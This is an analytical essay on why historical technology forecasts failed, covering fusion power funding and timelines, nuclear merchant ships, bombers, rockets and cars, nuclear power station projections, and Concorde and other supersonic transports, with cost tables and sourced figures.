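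Researchers learned to control the largest instabilities, but heat still escaped too fast. If collisions between particles were the only cause, doubling the magnetic field would cut the loss to a quarter. In many machines of the 1950s and 1960s, doubling the field only halved the loss, because turbulence was carrying particles across it. The tokamak, a ring-shaped Soviet design, retained heat much better. British physicists went to Moscow in 1969 and confirmed its high temperatures, and most national programmes then adopted the design.

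Progress after that was fast but fell short of the forecasts. Rowberg reports that the fusion power produced in tokamaks rose by a factor of nearly a trillion in about 30 years. In the early 1980s, US researchers hoped that their largest tokamak, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, would reach a scientific gain of 1, but in the 1990s it reached 0.27. The Joint European Torus (JET) in England set the tokamak record of 0.64 in 1997.

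### The 1976 plan and its price

Defenders of fusion argue that governments never paid for the programme the forecasts depended on. Their best evidence is the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). It described five funding paths, which it called "logics", rather than giving a single date for a demonstration power station.

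| Path | Funding | Demonstration plant | Cost from 1978 (billions of 1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | Possibly never | No total given |
| II | Moderate growth | Early 21st century | 16.2 |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | 14.8 |
| V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | 20.1 |

Path III was the reference case. Path IV would have cost slightly less in total because it involved fewer years of running costs.

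Congress provided far less. The appropriations in Rowberg's table, converted to 1978 dollars, total about $4.5 billion from 1978 to 1998, or 29 per cent of the cost of Path III. The gap widened from 1982, when the programme received about $320 million instead of the planned $755 million, to 1988, when it received about $190 million instead of $879 million. In 1980 Congress passed a law that set 2000 as the target for a demonstration plant, but did not appropriate the money. The General Accounting Office's *The Status of DOE's Implementation of the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* confirmed that funding was below the level envisioned in the law. *Reflections on Fusion's History* argues more generally that outside events, rather than the researchers, determined when the programme grew and shrank.

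The objection is right about the 1976 plan. Actual spending was closest to Path I, under which the planners had warned that a practical system "might never be built". The 1998 date depended on funding that was never provided, so the forecast was never tested.

Even with the money, the programme might still not have produced a power station by 1998. Under the plan, the pace depended on physics and engineering results as well as funding. Even on Path III, a demonstration plant would come in 1995 if tokamak results were good and in 2005 if they were disappointing. If they were poor, the planners would have to rethink the programme. The planners also did not know that the more a tokamak is heated, the faster it loses heat, which experimenters found in the early 1980s. Congress did pay for the plan's next big step, the Princeton machine, but the machine reached only about a quarter of the gain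 its builders had hoped for.

An earlier forecast is a better test of whether money was the main problem. In 1967 the US Atomic Energy Commission aimed to show within 10 or 11 years that fusion was scientifically feasible. The commission wanted the budget doubled by 1973, but Congress did not do this. Funding then rose, and by 1977 it was nearly seven times its 1967 level after inflation. The target date still passed without the demonstration, and twenty years later the best tokamaks were still well short of a gain of 1. Bhabha's forecast was not conditional on funding, and its deadline came before the 1976 plan existed.

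More money would probably still have brought fusion closer. The plan called for a machine in the mid-1980s to test a plasma that largely heats itself. The United States never built one, so some of the physics remained unknown partly for lack of funding. But money can speed up this kind of learning only so much. *Fusion power's future* (Turchi, 2022) compares fusion with electric rocket engines, which people also used to joke were always 30 years away. Engineers could build and test those engines quickly and often, and hundreds of spacecraft now use them. A large fusion experiment takes many years and billions of dollars. The planners estimated that spending almost $5 billion more than on Path III would bring the demonstration plant forward by only about eight years.

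The expected wait for fusion power grew longer over the decades. In 1980 Congress aimed for a demonstration plant in 20 years, but within a few years officials said practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away. Turchi, who has worked in the field for 60 years, observes that the predicted wait has roughly equalled the age of the research programme.

### Fusion in late 2026

The National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at a fuel capsule, is the only machine that has released more fusion energy than its heating system delivered to the fuel. It reached a scientific gain of 1.5 on 5 December 2022. According to Wurzel and Hsu, it had passed a gain of 1 eight times by May 2025, with a best result of 4.13. Shankland wrote in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* in August 2026 that it was still the only machine to have done so.

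The facility's lasers use about 300 megajoules of electricity to deliver about 2 megajoules of light, so even the record shot released about 3 per cent as much energy as the lasers had used. Its builders designed it mainly for nuclear weapons research. It fires at most a few times a day, while a laser power station would have to fire several times a second.

Magnetic machines run for longer but have not reached a gain of 1. In 2023 JET produced 69 megajoules from a single pulse, then a record for fusion energy, with a gain of 0.37. Its successor, ITER, is under construction in southern France and should produce 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, which is the gain of 10 in the table above. The member governments that signed the agreement to build ITER in 2006 expected a first plasma in 2016. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research will begin in 2034 and operation with deuterium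 and tritium in 2039. ITER will have no turbines and will generate no electricity.

Private companies give earlier dates. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, founded by MIT researchers, is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. In 2021 the company expected a gain above 1 by 2025, and it later moved the date to 2027. Shankland, writing on the company's blog, expects SPARC to be the next machine to reach a gain above 1. SPARC's stated mission is a gain of 2. That would be an important result, but it is only half the gain needed to break even in the example above.

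Commonwealth Fusion Systems is already planning a power station, ARC, in Virginia. August (2026) reports in *Less Than 10 Years?* that the company has applied for a grid connection in the 2030s, and Proctor (2026) reports in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* on its latest funding. In June, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics. The papers make the design more credible, but they are calculations about a plant that does not exist yet. Another company, Helion, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. It had earlier expected to produce net electricity in 2024 but did not.

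Most private machines have much further to go. Wurzel and Hsu put the triple product of Tokamak Energy's ST40 at 6.3 × 10¹⁸, about one seventieth of the value needed for a gain of 1. The companies' target dates have so far slipped by years rather than decades, but most were set too recently for longer delays to show.

Bhabha's forecast came true in 2022, 47 years late, if he meant a controlled release of more energy than the fuel received. If he meant electricity, as TIME assumed, it is 51 years overdue.

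A working fusion station would still have to compete on cost. The planners of 1976 aimed for power that was "economically competitive" and expected the fuel to cost almost nothing. Even with cheap fuel, the electricity would not be cheap if the plant were expensive to build and often out of service. Wurzel and Hsu note that most fusion companies have chosen designs that have so far produced weaker results than tokamaks or lasers, because the companies expect these designs to be cheaper or easier for the public to accept.

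Fusion's competitors have also improved. The price of solar panels has fallen by more than the factor of ten that Kline and Rosenberg thought necessary in 1986. Rowberg warned in 2000 that advances in solar power or fission could make fusion unnecessary. If the first commercial fusion plant opened in 2035 and the technology then spread at the median pace of the successful technologies in Gross and colleagues' study, it would reach widespread use in 2053.

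## Nuclear-powered ships, aircraft, rockets and cars

Forecasters in the 1950s had much stronger grounds for predictions about fission than about fusion, because fission reactors already worked. The US Navy launched a submarine powered by one in 1954. That year Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), predicted that the next generation would "travel effortlessly over the seas and under them and through the air", though the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, notes that he did not make clear what would power this future. The US government made firmer plans. It built a nuclear cargo ship that was supposed to be the first of many, and the Air Force set dates for a nuclear bomber. Soviet planners imagined fleets of nuclear flying boats that could carry 1,000 passengers, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The World Wasn’t Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* (2025).

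Very little of what forecasters predicted for nuclear-powered vehicles happened, and the reasons differed by vehicle. Nuclear merchant ships worked, but shipowners did not want them. Attempts to build a useful nuclear aircraft failed. Nuclear rocket engines ran on test stands but never flew, and nuclear cars remained models.

### Merchant ships

Newport News Shipbuilding signed an agreement with the AEC in November 1953 and designed reactors for merchant ships of several sizes. The American prototype, the NS *Savannah*, followed in 1959. It cost $46.9 million, including $28.3 million for the reactor and fuel core (Konrad 2010, *The World's First Nuclear Merchant Ship*).

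The ship worked as its designers had promised. It visited 55 ports between 1962 and 1965, then carried cargo commercially until 1970 for a shipping line that rented it from the government for a dollar a year. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Merchant Ships* reports that the power plant was available about 99 per cent of the time and had only two significant mechanical failures.

But it was expensive to run. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits US government spending, examined the accounts in 1970. GAO's *Costs of Operating the Nuclear Merchant Ship Savannah* puts the government's net cost at about $2.9 million a year, roughly $2 million more than the subsidy it paid for a comparable oil-fired ship on the same route. That figure leaves out depreciation and nuclear fuel. The *Savannah* needed a crew of 67, against 46 to 55 on similar ships. It also needed special crew training,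 a nuclear shore staff and its own servicing yard in Texas. The yard served only the *Savannah*, though officials thought it could easily have serviced ten ships.

The saving in oil was much too small to cover these costs. The US Maritime Administration's *N.S. Savannah History* estimates that an oil-fired ship would have burned nearly 29 million gallons, or about 64 gallons a mile, over the 454,675 miles that the *Savannah* sailed on 163 pounds of uranium. The ship averaged 80,000 miles a year in its first three commercial years, so it saved about 5.1 million gallons, or 121,000 barrels, each year. Oil cost less than $3 a barrel in 1972 and four times as much in 1974, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power at sea*.

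| Millions of dollars a year | *Savannah* alone | One of ten ships sharing the yard |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear crew training | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Nuclear shore staff | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Servicing yard | 1.16 | 0.12 |
| Total extra cost | 1.87 | 0.83 |
| Oil saved at $3 a barrel | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Oil saved at $12 a barrel | 1.46 | 1.46 |

Figures in *Why Did The NS Savannah Fail?*, from the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, give almost the same saving when calculated a different way. A 20,000-horsepower ship burned about 120 tons of oil a day, at $20 a ton. The *Savannah* would have needed 160 days a year to cover its distance at full speed, so the oil would have cost about $380,000 a year.

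Judging by the table, the American Nuclear Society seems optimistic in suggesting that the *Savannah* might have been able to compete after the oil price rose. At $12 a barrel, a lone ship would still have lost money. A ship in a fleet of ten would have gained about $630,000 a year, or less than $13 million over twenty years, under half the cost of the *Savannah*'s reactor and fuel core. Later reactors would probably have been cheaper, but this calculation also leaves out interest, the larger crew and replacement fuel.

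The *Savannah* was a poor test of how well a nuclear merchant ship could do, partly because it was built as a showpiece. It had a swimming pool and 30 staterooms, which stayed empty in commercial service because passengers would have cost more than they paid. It was also small beside the new container ships, according to National Geographic. A bigger, faster ship burns far more oil, so switching to nuclear power would save more on fuel, while the cost of training a crew would hardly change. Maritime Reporter (1973) published an argument for a nuclear ship of 120,000 horsepower, which would save $80 million in fuel over 20 years. After $19 million in extra building costs and $17 million in extra running costs, the owner would still be $44 million better off.

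Nobody built a fast nuclear container ship. More Than Shipping's *Nuclear Powered Merchant Vessels* reports that the *Savannah*'s operator proposed three, but the bill for them never passed. Owners could also respond to expensive oil more simply, by slowing down. The power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so sailing 10 per cent slower cuts the power needed by about a quarter.

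Liability and port access made private ownership harder still. Commercial insurers covered the *Savannah* for ordinary accidents, collecting about $369,000 in premiums and paying out $38,000 in claims. Their policies excluded nuclear accidents, for which the US government promised up to $500 million. The ship's managers also had to survey ports and negotiate entry with foreign governments, with help from the State Department. A cargo ship makes money by going wherever there is cargo, and few private owners could have made such arrangements for each port.

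Other countries had similar experiences. West Germany's *Otto Hahn*, an ore carrier, ran on a reactor from 1968 to 1979, before its owners replaced the reactor with diesel engines. Japan's *Mutsu* leaked radiation through its shielding on its first trial in 1974, and protesting fishermen kept it out of its home port for weeks. The ship completed its test voyages in the early 1990s but never carried commercial cargo.

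Russia is the exception, having operated nuclear icebreakers since 1959. Its nuclear cargo ship *Sevmorput* carried freight until 2012 and returned to service in 2016 after a refit. The state owns these ships, and they work in the Arctic, where refuelling is difficult and breaking ice takes a lot of power.

### Aircraft

The US Air Force began to study nuclear aircraft in 1946. A nuclear bomber could stay in the air for days, safe from a surprise attack on its base. In 1947 the Air Force insisted that it could demonstrate nuclear flight within five years. In 1948 the Lexington Project, a group of experts at MIT, reported that the job would take fifteen years and at least a billion dollars, and that guided missiles might make the aircraft obsolete by then. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Triumph of Political Gravity over Nuclear Flight* (2024) describes how supporters and opponents each quoted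 the parts of the report that suited them.

GAO's *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*, an audit from 1963, gives the later target dates.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | First flight expected | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Air Force | 1952 | 5 years |
| April 1952 | Air Force | 1956–57 | 4–5 years |
| September 1955 | General Electric | Late 1960 | 5 years |
| April 1957 | Air Force | Late 1963 or 1964 | 6–7 years |
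| July 1960 | Programme office | Mid-1965 | 5 years |

After fourteen years of work, the first flight was still five years away.

The engineers made progress in ground tests. In an ordinary jet engine, burning fuel heats compressed air, which rushes out of the back. General Electric's design heated the air by passing it through a reactor instead. At the end of 1955, at a test site in Idaho, its engineers shut off a jet engine's fuel and kept the engine running on reactor heat alone. Five years later, a reactor started two engines without chemical fuel. But the first test assembly weighed 80 tons and travelled on rails, and it gave off more gamma radiation than expected, so an aircraft would need even heavier shielding.

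The Air Force also flew a reactor aboard the NB-36H, a converted bomber. The plane made 47 flights between 1955 and 1957 on its ordinary engines, with the reactor in the bomb bay to test shielding and the effects of radiation. Brookings' *Converted B-36 Bomber NB-36H* gives the reactor's power as three megawatts, while Smithsonian magazine gives it as one. General Electric designed its last ground-test reactor, which was meant to run two jet engines, for up to 35 megawatts. Even with the NB-36H's small reactor, the crew sat in a 12-ton compartment of lead and rubber.

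Shielding was the central problem. It has to be thick enough to stop the radiation however small the vehicle is, so it takes up a larger share of a light vehicle's weight. Convair split the shielding on its planned NX-2 bomber between the reactor and the crew, because a shield that completely surrounded the reactor would have been too heavy, as the company's head of nuclear work explained in a magazine article of the time, *Details on the NX2*. According to the article, each cubic foot of cabin needed 50 to 500 pounds of shielding. A cabin ten feet long, wide and high would therefore have needed 25 to 250 tons, on a bomber that planners expected to weigh about 300. Some enthusiasts proposed saving weight by using older airmen, who would probably die of other causes before the radiation killed them.

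An aircraft can also crash, and in December 1958 the AEC decided that nuclear test flights could not use its Idaho site. They would have to start from a coast or an island and stay over the ocean. The AEC was already building an $8 million hangar for the bomber in Idaho, but no bomber was ever kept there.

President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961. It had cost $1.04 billion, and he expected the first experimental flight to cost at least another billion. The Lexington group had been roughly right about the cost and about missiles, but even its estimate of fifteen years was too short.

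Supporters blamed poor management, with some justification. GAO found that the programme's aims kept changing, and a congressional committee counted seven advisory committees in a decade. In 1959 the Pentagon's head of research complained instead that too much money had gone on trying to fly early and too little on a better reactor, leaving an engine that was at least four years from flight and could "just barely fly". Steadier management might have got an aircraft off the ground by the mid-1960s, but probably not a useful one. Two panels of Air Force officers had concluded in 1957 that nobody could build the bomber their service wanted with existing technology.

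The forecasts of a nuclear bomber failed because the technology did not work. Even if it had worked, the Air Force might not have bought many of the bombers. In 1959 the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported more research but could not name a military need for the aircraft. By 1961 long-range missiles could reach the same targets and had no crew to shield from radiation.

### Rockets and cars

A nuclear rocket avoids some of these difficulties, since it can carry its reactor far from the crew and start it in space. The reactor heats liquid hydrogen, which expands and shoots out of a nozzle. This gives roughly twice as much push from each kilogram of propellant as the best chemical rockets. NASA and the AEC developed such an engine, called NERVA, mainly for a crewed flight to Mars. In 1969 engineers started a complete test engine 28 times on a stand in Nevada. After the Moon landings the government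 cut NASA's budget and did not pay for a Mars mission, and NERVA ended in 1973. The engine worked on the ground, so forecasts that relied on it were wrong more about adoption than about whether the technology would work, although nobody had shown that it would work in space.

Interest in nuclear rockets has continued. Smithsonian magazine reported in 2025 that NASA and the Pentagon's research agency hoped to test one in space as soon as 2027. The agencies cancelled the project in 2025 because launches had become so much cheaper that a more efficient engine was less valuable.

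The nuclear car was hardly a forecast. In 1958 Ford showed a scale model of the Nucleon, which would have carried a small reactor behind the passengers. Ford gave no date for selling it and assumed that somebody would invent a light enough reactor and shielding, which nobody has done. The NB-36H aircraft's shielded crew compartment alone weighed several times as much as a family car.

### Why submarines succeeded

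The USS *Nautilus*, the nuclear submarine launched in 1954, impressed Congress so much that it came to expect too much of other nuclear vehicles. Early in 1955 the congressional committee on atomic energy met on board, 300 feet below the Atlantic, and told the Air Force and the AEC to "stop dawdling" over the nuclear aircraft. The committee thought, correctly, that the aircraft programme lacked the leadership Admiral Hyman Rickover had given the submarine. But Rickover also had an easier problem, because the *Nautilus* weighed more than 3,000 tons, about ten times as much as the planned bomber, and could easily carry its radiation shielding.

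Nuclear submarines succeeded and nuclear merchant ships did not because their buyers wanted different things. Weight was not the reason, since the *Savannah* also carried its shielding easily. A diesel submarine has to come up for air to run its engines and recharge its batteries. A reactor needs no air, so the *Nautilus* could stay under water at full speed for as long as its crew could bear it, and the Navy had no cheaper way to get that. The *Savannah*'s customers only wanted to move cargo across an ocean, which oil-fired ships already did for less.

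As a single large buyer, the Navy also avoided most of the costs that the *Savannah* faced. It spread the cost of training and dockyards over a whole fleet, used its own harbours and had a government to cover its liabilities. It did not need to persuade thousands of shipowners, insurers and port authorities. One determined buyer was enough, and the same may be true for some military uses of AI.

Even the Navy weighed the cost of reactors and, much like the shipowners, chose oil where it could do nearly the same job. It kept reactors in submarines and aircraft carriers, but by 1999 it had retired all its nuclear cruisers and relied on oil-burning ships in their place. Congress ordered new studies of the cost of nuclear propulsion between 2005 and 2007.

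### Power stations

On land, fission had many customers, but far fewer than forecasters expected. Orders boomed in the late 1960s. Resources for the Future's *Atomic Power Plants* reported that American utilities planned 30 new nuclear plants in less than ten months of 1967, and noted that the AEC had consistently raised its long-range projections.

At the end of 1972 the AEC published another forecast, *Nuclear power 1973-2000* (1972). It put US nuclear capacity in 2000 at between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts, or roughly 1,000 large reactors of about one gigawatt each. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences compares a government forecast of 1,200 gigawatts with the actual figure of 98, which makes the forecast about twelve times too high. Even the bottom of the AEC's range was more than eight times too high. Forecasters had expected almost 700 gigawatts of new capacity in the 1990s alone,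 but capacity fell slightly that decade.

This was a very large deployment error, and it explains why Smil counts fission among the disappointments. The AEC was counting on the boom in reactor orders to speed up. Utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. At that pace, they would have ordered about 600 by 1990, half the number in the 1,200-gigawatt forecast.

The early 1970s energy models that the American Academy reviewed all greatly overestimated US energy use in 2000. As demand grew more slowly and reactors became more expensive to build, utilities cancelled many of the plants they had ordered.

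## Supersonic airliners: flown for 27 years and bought by almost nobody

Concorde, like the nuclear cargo ship *Savannah*, did what its designers promised but cost too much for nearly all its intended customers. British and French manufacturers built it, and it carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from January 1976 until October 2003. In the 1960s, forecasters expected airlines to buy hundreds of such aircraft, known as supersonic transports or SSTs. Only two airlines bought Concorde, and they put 14 into service. Because Concorde worked, the sales forecasts were deployment errors.

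### The forecasts

Until the 1960s, faster airliners had always sold well. According to a FlightGlobal article on high-speed flight, the industry assumed this would continue. In *Trends in Commercial Air Transport*, two Boeing engineers, Goodmanson and Romberg, wrote that supersonic transports (SSTs) would probably handle most long-haul traffic. Even while developing the 747, a large subsonic jet, Boeing expected faster aircraft to replace it on passenger routes and leave it carrying freight.

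Aviation Week's *Concorde Prototypes In Production (1967)* (2015) reprints the Concorde partners' forecast that they would sell 350 aircraft by 1980, but up to 40 per cent fewer if noise kept Concorde from flying supersonically over land. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that airlines would want about 500 American SSTs by 1990. *U.S. Seeks to Enter the Supersonic Transport Business* (Downs, 1967) reported that the industry expected about $40 billion in sales. The highest forecast came in 1971 from Sir George Edwards, chairman of Concorde's British maker, as quoted in a reader's letter to FlightGlobal.

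| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Airline industry conference, 1967 | 1,250 SSTs from 1972 to 1978 | Fewer than 20 in airline service |
| Concorde partners, 1967 | 350 Concordes by 1980, or about 210 if barred from supersonic flight over land | 14 in service |
| FAA, 1960s | 500 American SSTs by 1990 | None |
| Edwards, 1971 | 1,500 Concordes and successors in service by 2000 | About a dozen Concordes, no successors |

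Many of these forecasts relied on the argument that a faster aircraft can make more trips, so an airline needs fewer aircraft. In 1959 Robert Six, the president of Continental Airlines, told shareholders that an SST would cost two and a half times as much as a subsonic jet but do more than three times the work, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*. Magruder (1971), who ran the American programme, said its SST would be "twice as productive" as a 747.

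Magruder's department had calculated productivity by multiplying cruising speed by the number of seats. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of *Advice and Dissent*, objects that this ignored fuel, cargo, range and time on the ground. Time on the ground makes a large difference. If a Concorde crosses the Atlantic in 3.5 hours and a 747 in 7.5, and each then spends two hours at the airport, the Concorde completes only 1.7 crossings for each one by the 747, despite being more than twice as fast in the air. With 100 seats against about 350, it can carry only about half as many passengers a day.

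### Orders, options and cancellations

Airlines showed plenty of interest in Concorde before they had to commit to buying it. In December 1972 a British minister told Parliament that the British and French state airlines had ordered nine aircraft between them, and that 12 other airlines held 48 options (Hansard, 1972). An option reserved a place in the queue without obliging the airline to buy. It was a cheap precaution in case a rival went supersonic, so it was weak evidence of demand.

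Pan American, the leading American international airline, decided not to confirm its options, and the other foreign airlines also withdrew, according to the Air Line Pilots Association. By June 1976, five months after Concorde entered service, Hansard (1976) recorded only nine sales. The manufacturers built 20 aircraft, including six for development and testing, and the last five went to the same two airlines. The total of 14 sales was about 4 per cent of the main 1967 forecast, and 7 per cent of the lower forecast that allowed for restrictions over land.

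The Soviet Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968, before Concorde, but had a much shorter career. One crashed at the Paris Air Show in 1973. The Soviet airline Aeroflot began carrying passengers on it between Moscow and Alma-Ata in November 1977 and stopped after seven months and 55 flights. The aircraft was unreliable and extremely noisy inside, so it barely met the basic requirements of an airliner.

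The American supersonic transport never flew. President Kennedy committed the government to it in 1963, partly because Britain and France had begun work on Concorde and Pan American had taken options on six of the aircraft. He asked for operating costs comparable to those of subsonic jets. *The Supersonic Transport* reports that the Stanford Research Institute, which supplied his market estimates, had already found "no economic justification" for the programme.

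Boeing won the contest with the 2707, whose wings would swing back for fast flight. But the machinery to move them was too heavy, and the company had to start again with a fixed wing. By 1969 the design weighed 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's limit. The Senate voted 52 to 41 against further funding in December 1970, and Congress ended the project in 1971. Government and industry had spent about $1 billion by then, and Boeing had not finished a prototype.

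The FAA's forecast of 500 American SSTs was therefore a capability error, unlike the forecasts for Concorde. Nobody has yet shown that a 300-seat airliner can fly at nearly three times the speed of sound, let alone do so as cheaply as a subsonic jet.

### Fuel, seats and range

An aircraft in level flight needs enough thrust to overcome its drag. The ratio of lift to drag measures how efficiently it holds itself up:

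thrust needed = weight ÷ lift-to-drag ratio

The lift-to-drag ratio is about 17 for a 747 and a little over 7 for Concorde at twice the speed of sound. Each tonne of Concorde therefore needed more than twice as much thrust. Much of the extra drag came from shock waves, which carry energy away from any aircraft flying faster than sound. Concorde also weighed about twice as much per seat. Its engines were unusually efficient at high speed, but this made up for only part of the difference.

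In testimony to Congress, the engineer Laurence Moss calculated that the Boeing SST would burn 0.33 pounds of fuel per seat per mile, about twice as much as a 747. On a flight from London to New York, about 3,450 miles, that comes to roughly 520 kilograms per seat on the SST and 260 on the 747. Concorde, which had 100 seats, burned roughly 75 tonnes on the crossing, or about 750 kilograms per seat.

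| Aircraft | Seats | Fuel for the crossing (tonnes) | Fuel per seat (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 747 | 350 | 91 | 260 |
| Boeing 2707, as planned | 300 | 156 | 520 |
| Concorde | 100 | 75 | 750 |

Concorde used slightly less fuel than a 747 but had less than a third as many seats, so it burned about three times as much per seat. Kline and Rosenberg give a far higher ratio, at least 15, for fuel costs per passenger mile. Even a half-empty Concorde would have burned only about six times as much per passenger as a full 747.

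The small cabin also raised other costs per passenger, because an airline had to spread crew wages, maintenance and the price of the aircraft over 100 seats. Concorde's designers could not easily add more seats, because fuel made up about half the aircraft's take-off weight and passengers only about a twentieth. At maximum take-off weight, every extra five tonnes of fuel displaced about half the passengers.

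The same problem limited its range. Concorde could fly from London or Paris to New York, but it could not cross the Pacific without stopping. On Concorde's first day of service, Air France's flight from Paris to Rio de Janeiro had to refuel in Dakar. Stops like this used up much of the time passengers had paid to save.

### The sonic boom and the Oklahoma City tests

A supersonic aircraft creates shock waves along its whole length. On the way to the ground they merge into two, one from the nose and one from the tail, and people hear them as a sonic boom, a crack like thunder. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic, not just when it passes the speed of sound, and can be heard across a strip of land tens of miles wide.

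Heavier aircraft generally make louder booms, so designers had to choose between a quieter boom and lower operating costs. In a 1966 study of this choice, Boeing measured the boom by the sudden rise in air pressure at the ground, in pounds per square foot (psf). It estimated that an SST limited to 1.2 psf on American domestic routes would cost about 60 per cent more to operate than a subsonic jet of the mid-1970s. Relaxing the limit to 1.6 psf would cut the difference to 35 per cent.

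The FAA chose the cheaper, louder aircraft. An official told the *New York Times*, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." Kennedy's proposal had limited the sonic boom to 1.5 pounds per square foot (psf) in cruising flight and compared a boom of 2.5 psf to a nearby explosion. The final 2707 design would have averaged 2 psf in cruising flight and 3.5 psf while accelerating.

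By then the FAA had good evidence of how the public would react. In 1964 it had arranged for aircraft to fly over Oklahoma City at supersonic speed eight times a day for five months, producing about 1,200 booms with an average overpressure of 1.3 pounds per square foot. At the end, 73 per cent of the residents polled felt they could learn to tolerate booms of this strength. The other 27 per cent would be about 80,000 people in a city of 300,000. More than 15,000 people complained, and almost 5,000 claimed for damage such as broken glass and cracked plaster. The government paid out $218,000.

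These results probably made the American SST look more acceptable than it would have been, since its booms would have been much stronger than the ones in the test. But the FAA still assumed in many of its market studies that SSTs could fly at full speed over land. In 1968 the programme's director, General Jewell Maxwell, said he believed people would come to accept the boom, as they had accepted the unpleasant side effects of other transport.

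William Shurcliff, a physicist who campaigned in his spare time, did much to turn the public against supersonic transports (SSTs). He founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and sent newspapers maps of the areas that SSTs would disturb. A National Academy of Sciences committee saw no prospect of making sonic booms dramatically quieter, according to American Heritage's *Here Comes Superplane*.

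In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. The agency limited speed instead of noise because researchers could not find a level of sonic boom that people would accept, according to *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), an FAA proposal to replace the ban.

### The ban, the oil price and the 747

The Concorde partners expected the ban to prevent up to 140 of 350 forecast sales. Actual sales fell 336 short of the forecast, so by this rough measure the ban accounts for at most about 40 per cent of the shortfall. The partners may have underestimated its effect, because airlines such as United and Braniff flew mainly over land and had little use for an aircraft that was fast only over water. But to explain the whole shortfall, the ban would have to have prevented more than twice as many sales as the partners' highest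 estimate.

Oil prices explain less than people often suppose, because several airlines gave up their Concorde options before the oil embargo drove prices up in October 1973. According to Heritage Concorde, a site on the aircraft's history, Air Canada cancelled in June 1972, United in November 1972, Braniff in February 1973 and Lufthansa in April 1973. The ban could still have been a cause, since the Nixon administration had already promised in 1969 that SSTs would not fly supersonically over the country.

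The extra fuel was not very expensive by the standards of Concorde's passengers either. Each Concorde seat needed about 490 kilograms (nearly four barrels) more fuel than a seat on a 747. At the oil prices given earlier for nuclear ships, this much crude cost about $12 in 1972 and $46 in 1974. Jet fuel cost somewhat more than crude, but Concorde's passengers were paying more than the first-class fare. Higher oil prices did more harm to the idea of supersonic travel for everyone, and gave airlines another reason not to reconsider.

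The 747 and the other wide-body jets probably hurt SST sales the most. *Variables Affecting a Supersonic Transport Market*, a chapter of a 1980 study for the US Congress, describes how these aircraft reduced the cost of flying each seat a mile. This made it much harder for an SST to compete on cost. Airlines had also bought more large jets than they could fill, which left them little money for a second fleet of expensive aircraft. In 1971 Magruder quoted a complaint that there were "more seats than there are bottoms to fill them". Boeing eventually built 1,574 747s, slightly more than Edwards had forecast for Concorde and its successors.

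In a 2016 paper for the Mercatus Center, Dourado and Hammond put more of the blame on regulation, arguing that the ban over land limited the market for companies that wanted to build SSTs. They are right about that, but the ban alone does not explain why so few airlines bought Concorde, which could legally cross the Atlantic at full speed. Pan American, Japan Air Lines and Qantas all had long ocean routes and had reserved Concordes, but none of them bought one.

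Airport noise rules caused some trouble on these routes, and New York's port authority kept Concorde out until late 1977. No new buyers appeared after it was allowed in. British Airways made an operating profit from Concorde in the 1980s after raising fares, but it had paid almost nothing for some of its aircraft and did not have to recover the cost of developing them. The market for very fast, very expensive travel between a few rich cities was small enough for 14 aircraft to serve.

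The Soviet government let the Tu-144 fly supersonically over land, and it still failed. This is weaker evidence about the effect of banning such flights, because the plane's poor reliability would probably have ended its career under any rules.

Forecasts that took the ban into account were also much too high. The 1980 congressional study assumed that a future SST could fly supersonically only over water. It still estimated a market of 300 to 500 aircraft by 2010 if engineers could make one that was economical and acceptably quiet near airports, but nobody built such an aircraft.

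The ban may have harmed Concorde's successors more than Concorde. Because it limited speed rather than noise, even a manufacturer that made supersonic flight quiet would still have needed special permission to fly at those speeds over the United States. This gave companies little reason to pay for the research.

### The revival since 2025

Engineers now have two ways to reduce the boom. One is to shape the aircraft so that its shock waves do not merge, which should turn the boom into a soft thump. NASA built the X-59, a long, thin experimental aircraft, to test this. It first flew in October 2025 and first exceeded the speed of sound on 5 June 2026, as Hatfield (2026) reports in *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*. A week later it reached the conditions it was designed for, 1.4 times the speed of sound at 55,000 feet, according to Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach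 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026). By the end of October it had made more than 40 flights, according to AIN's *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary* (2026). NASA plans to fly it over towns and ask residents what they hear, as in the Oklahoma City tests but with what should be a quieter boom.

The other method is to fly only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels about 15 per cent faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising height, so shock waves bend upwards as they descend. If the aircraft is slow enough, they turn back before reaching the ground. In early 2025 Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company, flew its small XB-1 test aircraft this way and reported that no boom reached the ground. It hopes to fly at up to 1.3 times the speed of sound by this method when the weather is favourable. That is about 50 per cent faster than an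 ordinary airliner but much slower than Concorde.

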